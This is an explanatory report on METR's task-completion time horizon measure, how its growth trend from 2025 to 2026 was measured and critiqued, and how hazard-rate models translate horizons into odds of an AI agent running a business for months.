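# Forecasting when AI agents can run businesses unsupervised from the trend in task length

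## What a task time horizon measures and what running a business requires

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It reads a goal, issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command, until it marks the task as finished. Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that agents can complete has doubled every few months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Many people now extend the trend to estimate when an agent could run a business for weeks or months without anyone correcting it.

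David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research. METR chose tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity partly for that reason and partly because a program can check the answers. It did not build the measure to forecast when AI agents can run businesses. No program can check whether a manager ran a shop well, so applying the number to a shop requires looking at how METR calculates it.

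### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts from a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, and Kwa and colleagues used one with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. A mid-length task takes 56 minutes and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it. The longest take up to 30 hours.

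Each task gets a human time, which is how long a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete it. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and pays bonuses for success and speed. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate. Attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts because, Rein says, people fail for reasons unrelated to the task, such as boredom, an unfamiliar tool, or a pay scheme that rewards quitting early to try something easier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%.

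Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person with little prior context, and someone who knows the work can be much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An insider might therefore finish a one-hour task in ten minutes or less.

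Then the agents try. METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that hands it tools and feeds back results, and lets it attempt each task several times: about eight in the 2025 paper, six in the current procedure set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

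$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time of the task, and METR fits *h* and β for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon on the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is the shorter human time at which the same curve crosses 80%. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

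Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms). The curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the agents that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Because the 50% horizon and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, points out that improving on very long tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon.

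METR repeats this for each leading model and plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time it takes for the best time horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

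A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it goes wrong. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Nor does a two-hour horizon guarantee success on any particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its record on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is a problem for a business owner because a second attempt would often fix a random failure, but it didn't help on the tasks GPT-5 failed every time.

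### Is a year of shopkeeping one long task?

Task length is at least a sensible measure to apply to running a shop. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected to Rein that solving a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, yet people who know how to do either take about the same time. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already solve problems that very few people can solve, but still fail at errands. Human completion time is meant to reflect something closer to the number of actions a task requires. That suits shopkeeping rather well, since a small shop requires a great many decisions, some of which depend on each other, but hardly any of them call for rare knowledge.

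It is hard to tell how many of the tasks in running a business depend on each other. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up without communicating. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

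Some of a shop's work can be split into separate days, but some depends on what happened earlier. Two people could serve Tuesday's and Wednesday's customers without talking to each other. But whether stock runs out on Friday depends on Tuesday's order, the supplier's invoice is due in thirty days whoever is working, and a discount promised to a regular customer has to be honored when the customer comes back. A price cut this week also changes what people expect to pay next week.

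One can judge how much a shop's days depend on one another by imagining that a different competent stranger takes over every morning with a two-page note covering stock, unpaid bills, current prices and open promises. If the shop would do fine, its year is close to 250 one-day tasks, with the note as part of each day's work. If it would do badly, because the manager's value lies in knowing which supplier lies about delivery dates and why last spring's promotion failed, the year is much more like the debugging example. A vending machine is probably close to the first case and a café with staff close to the second.

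The two readings differ by a factor of about 250. A working day is 8 hours, while a working year is about 2,000, based on the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues use. The shorter reading is not necessarily easier to meet, because a shop needs nearly all of its 250 working days to go tolerably. How daily failures add up over months depends on a model of failure, which the horizon alone does not supply.

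The long reading may also matter even where the days look separate. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees start producing value around then, once they have learnt how the company works. An agent with a one-month horizon might pick up context in the same way, in which case the "little prior context" in the definition would matter less and less.

### Unsupervised operation and the clocks involved

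Unsupervised operation means that the agent makes and corrects all business decisions itself. People may do physical jobs on its instructions, such as refilling a shelf. If an employee notices that the agent is selling below cost and changes the price, the operation no longer counts as unsupervised, however small the correction.

A time horizon doesn't distinguish between working with a manager's feedback and working alone. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. It answers that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a human. The measured runs are unsupervised in the sense that nobody corrects the agents during them. But METR's staff supply the goal, the instructions and the test of success beforehand,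 which is a good part of what a manager does. Rein mentions a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, largely because the difficulty in real work is often finding out what one should be doing.

Claims about agents running a business "for a month" can also refer to calendar time, simulated time or human time. Calendar time is the time in which a real shop opens, waits for deliveries and pays rent. Simulated time is the time that passes inside a program imitating a business, where a month can take far less than a real month to run. Human time is the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. If the owner of a small online shop spends two hours a day on decisions, a calendar month contains about 60 hours of human time, well under half a working month, and the rest of the month is waiting. Surviving a simulated year therefore doesn't show that an agent has a one-year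 time horizon. Comparing the two would require timing people on the same job and deciding whether the year counts as one task.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it will be $2^{m/D}$ times its present value after *m* months. Solving for the month in which it reaches a target gives

$$\text{months needed} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

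Suppose, hypothetically, that the present 50% horizon is 10 hours, the doubling time is 5 months and the target is 160 hours. The target is 16 times the present horizon, so reaching it takes four doublings, or 20 months. If the target must instead be met at 80% success, and the present 80% horizon is 2 hours, the target is 80 times the present horizon. Reaching it then takes about 6.3 doublings, or nearly 32 months.

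Errors in the present horizon change the formula's forecast much less than errors in the doubling time. For OpenAI's model o1, Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which put a one-month horizon 4.8 years away. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, while halving the horizon would add only 0.6. This helps, because the horizon estimates are less reliable. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. In the invented case, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by six months.

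Any date that comes out of the formula rests on four assumptions, and the arithmetic can't test any of them.

Forecasting from the trend assumes that it will continue. Rein thinks of the trend as closer to an economic model than a fact about machine learning, because competing firms have been putting fast-growing amounts of money and computing power into training, and they may not be able to keep doing so. Kwa and colleagues think that AI that speeds up AI research would steepen the trend, but that recent gains from training models to act as agents might not be repeated. Multiplying human time by the same amount also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AIs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs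 barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The increases in difficulty look more regular past 30 minutes, but the tasks in the 2025 suite stopped at 30 hours, far short of a working month.

The forecast also requires the trend to carry over to business work. The research group Epoch AI points out that a horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it, and that using chess in the 1990s would have produced absurd predictions. METR's tasks mostly have unchanging surroundings, no rivals or colleagues, loose budgets and mistakes that can be fixed later, whereas a shop has none of these features. However, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on tasks with more of the features of real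 work but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds for shops, the time horizon for business work would stay a fixed number of doublings behind the one for software and grow at the same rate.

To apply the trend to a business, a forecaster must first express the business as a task length. A year of shopkeeping could count as 8 hours or 2,000, depending on how closely the forecaster judges each day's work to be tied to the next. The difference is eight doublings, or 40 months in the invented case, which is twice the length of the entire forecast.

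The success rate used in the forecast must also be high enough for the business owner. An even chance of getting through a month may be fine for someone who can open a hundred tiny online shops and keep the survivors, but it is useless to someone whose lease and loan depend on a single business. METR says that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. That would give a cautious owner the doubling time for a forecast, but the formula also needs a current horizon, and nobody has one at 99%.

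## METR's measured trend in software tasks, March 2025 to November 2026

Every extrapolation of the trend starts from METR's measurements on software tasks. METR has used three task suites, published in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. Over those 20 months, the best 50% horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours, and METR's reported doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. The models got much better, but part of the fall in doubling time comes from changes to the tasks.

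### Three task suites

Kwa and colleagues published the original trend in March 2025. On their 170 tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. They found that horizons doubled every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 each year. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a trend that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data would drastically change the estimated ceiling.

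In January 2026 METR released a second suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

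METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time, in days, depends on both the suite and the year in which one starts counting:

| Models released since | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row could hardly change, because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other two rows, roughly the same models seem to improve about a fifth faster on the new suite. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, rose from 4.8 hours to 5.3. The gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

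The starting year of the trend affects a forecast more than the choice of task suite does. Five doublings take about 32 months if the doubling time is 196 days, and about 15 months if it is 89 days.

The January suite soon became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It also reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. When few are left, the estimate depends on a handful of results.

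Analysts' choices also matter more at that point. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) presents this as one example of how the results become more sensitive as agents solve more of the suite. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks. But the correction lowered the horizons of older models by less, so it also changed the slope.

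On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Mythos was the last model on the chart. METR left out several later or competing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and says its capacity is too limited to make the chart a complete record.

METR released the third suite in November. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also added more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that the best models can finish about a working week's work, though 27 hours is just over three eight-hour days. Faisal also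 notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

Horizons measured on the three suites don't form a single trend, so a doubling time is meaningful only for models that METR has tested on the same tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January suite. Going from there to 27 hours a year later takes 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. Starting instead from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 gives one every 4.2 months, and METR's own figure is 3.6 months. These figures differ probably because the November tasks are harder than older tasks of the same length, so a 27-hour horizon takes more ability on the November tasks than on the older ones.

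### Why the trend sped up

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January results, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year.

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. It works best when a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

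The pattern of the speed-up fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and so could easily have missed a change of pace.

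If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, a similar one is unlikely for agents running a shop. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but the effect of a price change takes weeks to appear, and even then it is hard to separate from the effects of the weather and nearby competitors.

*METR Time Horizons* expects growth to return to its earlier, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing power that companies spend on training. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the cost of training a model. A company can then do ten times as much of it and pay only 9% more. If it already accounts for half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Companies can therefore scale it up cheaply only once, and after that it can grow no faster than the total budget. This argument is sound but leaves out the possibility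 that companies will find ways to get more from the same computing power. The November update shows no return to the earlier pace yet.

An earlier forecast of a sudden jump did not come true. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited the argument that a great expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. Estimates over such short periods are shaky. With a few more models from the autumn, METR's doubling time for the period since 2024 on the same suite was 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year.

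AI may also be speeding up its own development, which should steepen the trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response, and all of them now expect that in 2027 a company could replace its human researchers with AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows development.

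However, outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if METR's estimate is right, help from AI can't explain how the speed-up began. The faster pace goes back to 2024, when models such as GPT-4o had horizons of under ten minutes and could hardly have taken over much research. The horizon trend also shows no further acceleration since then. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reports for November 2026 is the same as the 109 days it found on its original suite for models since 2024, and longer than the 89 days on the January suite. A recent acceleration inside one company might show up only in models it hasn't released yet.

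So there is one reason to expect slower growth and another to expect faster growth, and the past data don't settle which will have the larger effect. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trend models to the January data. The models predict results left out of the fitting about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. In March 2025, METR preferred an exponential to a straight line and a hyperbola, but that comparison doesn't rule out smaller departures from the exponential in either direction.

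### How sound the measurement is

The lack of long tasks made the estimates less reliable well before METR posted its 16-hour warning. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks, a company could noticeably raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The shortage also widens the confidence intervals. For Opus 4.5, METR gave a range of 1.8 to 21 hours on the original suite and 2.8 to 12 hours on the January suite, which still spans two doublings.

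Six attempts by an AI at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, because repeated attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. More varied long tasks would help most, but they are slow to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

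*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the straight line is almost automatic, because given a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. METR also mostly adds models that it expects to set a record, and developers are trying to improve on this kind of task.

This seems only partly right. Under the logistic curve, each extra solved task multiplies the horizon, but the curve doesn't determine how often someone releases a model that solves more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the horizons are fitted without using release dates, and they accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* adds that other curves relating success to task length also give an exponential trend. The point about developers is harder to answer. If they train for tasks like METR's, the growth can be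 real on those tasks and still carry over badly to others.

Witkin presses that point in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Its defenders often answer that other tests show similar trends. Witkin replied on Transformer that those tests share many of METR's faults: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and the leading companies tune their models aggressively for all of them. If the tests share these sources of error, their agreement adds little evidence for the trend.

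The guessed times are probably the least serious of these faults. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the guessed ones, the confidence intervals of the horizons widened by only 14%. Reanalyzing METR's data can't show how much unrealistic tasks and targeted training matter, because that depends on how agents would do on work that METR never gave them.

ErnestScribbler's main result is that doubling times move by less than 10% while horizons can be off by a factor of 2.3. This is because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error of that size would put the November horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would move the date at which the horizon reaches a given target by about four months in either direction.

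An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests one that can't be tested with the public data: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the human times for long tasks would be too short and the horizons of recent models too low. If the one-hour horizon of March 2025 is right but the 27 hours of November 2026 should be 54, the period would contain 5.8 doublings instead of 4.8, and the doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to 3.5. The November suite may have a similar problem, since estimates of how long a week-long task takes could easily be further off than estimates for a ten-minute one, though nobody knows whether they would be too high or too low.

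Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Their fit changes the horizons of models in the lower half of that range most, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. They then estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's line therefore seems to track a steady rise in ability at software tasks, but the conversion of that ability into hours is doubtful.

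Nobody has measured how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should hold for longer tasks, and think the curve could turn flat or steep again. Agents will progress from 40-hour to 160-hour tasks very quickly if the longer tasks are barely harder for them, but the same growth in ability might take years to get them there if the longer tasks are far harder. A forecast that counts doublings up to a working month assumes something in between.

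### How forecasts from the trend have fared

A horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. METR's measurement for that month was 27 hours, nearly four times as long, and on harder tasks. A doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours. People who relied on the long-run trend of seven months were right that growth would continue, but they greatly underestimated its speed.

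Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more careful forecast on 14 January 2026. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. The forecast gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

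Less than two months later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on tasks like those in METR's suite would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

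The November reading is closer to the January forecast, but it can't settle which forecast was better, because both were about the older kind of task. At 27 hours, it is close to the January median of 24 and well inside the range, while 100 hours is almost two doublings away, or nearly seven months at the current pace. If the tasks were comparable, this might suggest that Cotra had overreacted to a single noisy measurement, whose confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the older tasks, though, the best models of November might well have a horizon far above 27 hours. The January suite can't be used to check this, because its readings become unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra had foreseen this problem in March, and expected METR's staff to struggle to create similar tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of the year.

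Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a useful measure once it reaches several weeks. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. Cotra suspects that most long software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going, with some planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

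Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a long project benefit from an understanding of the whole project that isn't in the written plans, and splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, agents cost little enough to run, and tire of the work so little, that they can keep far more detailed records than people do. Such records would also make running a shop for a year more like doing a series of short tasks.

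Other forecasters have also moved towards faster progress. Among Lifland and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress. Before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, he gave a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After the estimate, the group moved its forecasts to 2027 and called the size of the speed-up very unexpected. Unlike Cotra's revision, which followed a published measurement, the group's rests on an estimate whose evidence is mostly redacted.

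Both revisions are a reason not to assume the trend will soon stall just because its continuation sounds extreme. They are weaker evidence about shops, because they concern software and AI research.

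## The half-life model applied to months of operation

A working month of 167 hours is about six times as long as the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November 2026. To estimate an agent's chance of getting through that month, a forecaster needs a rule for how fast the success rate falls as tasks grow past the horizon. Nobody has measured this beyond about 30 hours, so the rule has to come from a theory of how agents fail.

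### A constant hazard

The simplest theory is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it for the data of Kwa and colleagues and found that it fits them roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Statisticians call the chance that an attempt fails in the next unit of time, given that it has not failed yet, the hazard. Time here is human time. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

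$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance at 27 hours, 25% at 54 and 12.5% at 81. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. Under this law, past survival makes no difference. An agent that has worked for 27 hours without failing has the same chance of getting through the next 27 as one that has just started.

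Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of steps, each of which can end the attempt. If the steps carry equal and independent risks and the agent must pass all of them, its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. The steps can also be unequal, as long as a stretch of work carries the same total risk however it is divided, so that one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

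If the hazard were constant, it also wouldn't matter whether we count a year of running a shop as one long task or 250 short ones. If every day has to go right, the chance of success is the same either way.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same law from the accuracy of single steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and a single mistake fails the whole task, its 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is 138. A gain of half a percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially while gains in single-step accuracy get smaller and smaller.

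An owner who wants better than even odds of success has to give the agent shorter tasks. Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by about 3, the 95% horizon is *h* divided by 13.5, and the 99% horizon is *h* divided by 69. For a 27-hour agent, the horizon is 8.7 hours at 80%, 2 hours at 95%, and 23 minutes at 99%. Ord also calculated that, at METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

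The 80% horizons METR measured are somewhat shorter than the half-life model implies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of the third the model implies, a difference Ord put within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that their agents' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

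The human results fit a constant hazard less well. People had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might average over people of different ability. He claimed only that a constant hazard was roughly right and a good baseline for spotting deviations.

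### A falling hazard, and a month worked through

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. It has a second parameter, the shape *k*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this reduces to the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so Ord gave more weight to *k* being significantly below 1 for every model than to a better fit. The values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, against about 0.37 for humans. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

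The shape hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point of a task. Ord had pointed out in the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that dividing the hazard by some factor at all times is the only change that multiplies the horizon at every success rate by that factor. The 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. If this continues, agents will get longer horizons without gaining the human advantage on very long tasks.

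METR's logistic curve can also serve as a survival curve. In the same notation it is $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, which statisticians call log-logistic. Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) fitted it to ten leading models on METR's January suite and found slopes β between about 0.6 and 1. For slopes in that range, the curve's hazard falls throughout, like that of a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1.

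The table below applies the three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The numbers are illustrative, because the curves' shapes come from earlier models on METR's older tasks and nobody has checked any of the curves at these lengths.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing an 8-hour task | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 13% | 19% |
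| Chance of completing a 2,000-hour task | practically zero | 0.01% | 3% |
| 95% horizon | 2 hours | 21 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5 minutes |

A 167-hour month is 6.2 half-lives of 27 hours, and halving that many times leaves a 1.4% chance of getting through it. The Weibull curve first raises 6.2 to the power of 0.6, which leaves about three halvings, or 13%. The choice of curve changes the chance by more than a factor of ten, even though all three curves agree at 27 hours. The Weibull shape parameter matters nearly as much. Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the chance for the month drops from 13% to 3%.

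The curves that give better odds over a month give worse odds over a day, because with the 50% point fixed, a curve that falls more slowly after that point also rises more slowly toward certainty as tasks get shorter. Switching from a constant hazard to a Weibull curve makes a month look feasible, but it also implies that the same agent reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of under a minute and a half.

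METR's data don't show which curve is right. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data. When fitted to real data, the curves differed more at high reliability than they do in the table, and the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord calls horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

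When the hazard isn't constant, the chance of getting through a month depends on whether the month is one task or many. The 13% applies to a month that is a single 167-hour task. If the month is 21 separate working days, the Weibull agent has to succeed 21 times at 72%, which gives it a chance of about 0.1%. The log-logistic agent's chance is also about 0.1%, while the constant hazard still gives between 1 and 2%. A falling hazard therefore helps only a business in which getting through the first week makes the second week safer. A vending machine, whose days hardly depend on one another, would do worse under these curves than under the half-life model.

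### Mixed difficulty gives the same curve

A horizon curve compares different tasks rather than following an agent through one task. METR's ten-hour tasks, for example, are not continuations of its one-hour tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and this variation alone can make the hazard appear to fall.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 80 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 8 hours, and that the hazard within each task is constant. With both kinds pooled, the agent's success rate is 72% on 8-hour tasks, 25% on 80-hour tasks and 23% on 88-hour tasks. Increasing task length from 0 to 8 hours eliminates 28% of the successes, but increasing it from 80 to 88 hours eliminates only 7%, because almost every 80-hour task that the agent completes is an easy one. An analyst who saw only the pooled curve would wrongly conclude that an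 agent becomes less likely to fail in each hour the longer it works on a task.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao showed that every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can be reproduced exactly by averaging over tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, if tasks share one Weibull shape and differ only in difficulty, the horizon curve sets a lower limit on that shape but no upper limit. A slope of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls slightly within each task, stays constant, or rises steeply. In a simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of mixed difficulty, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 that changed Ord's mind.

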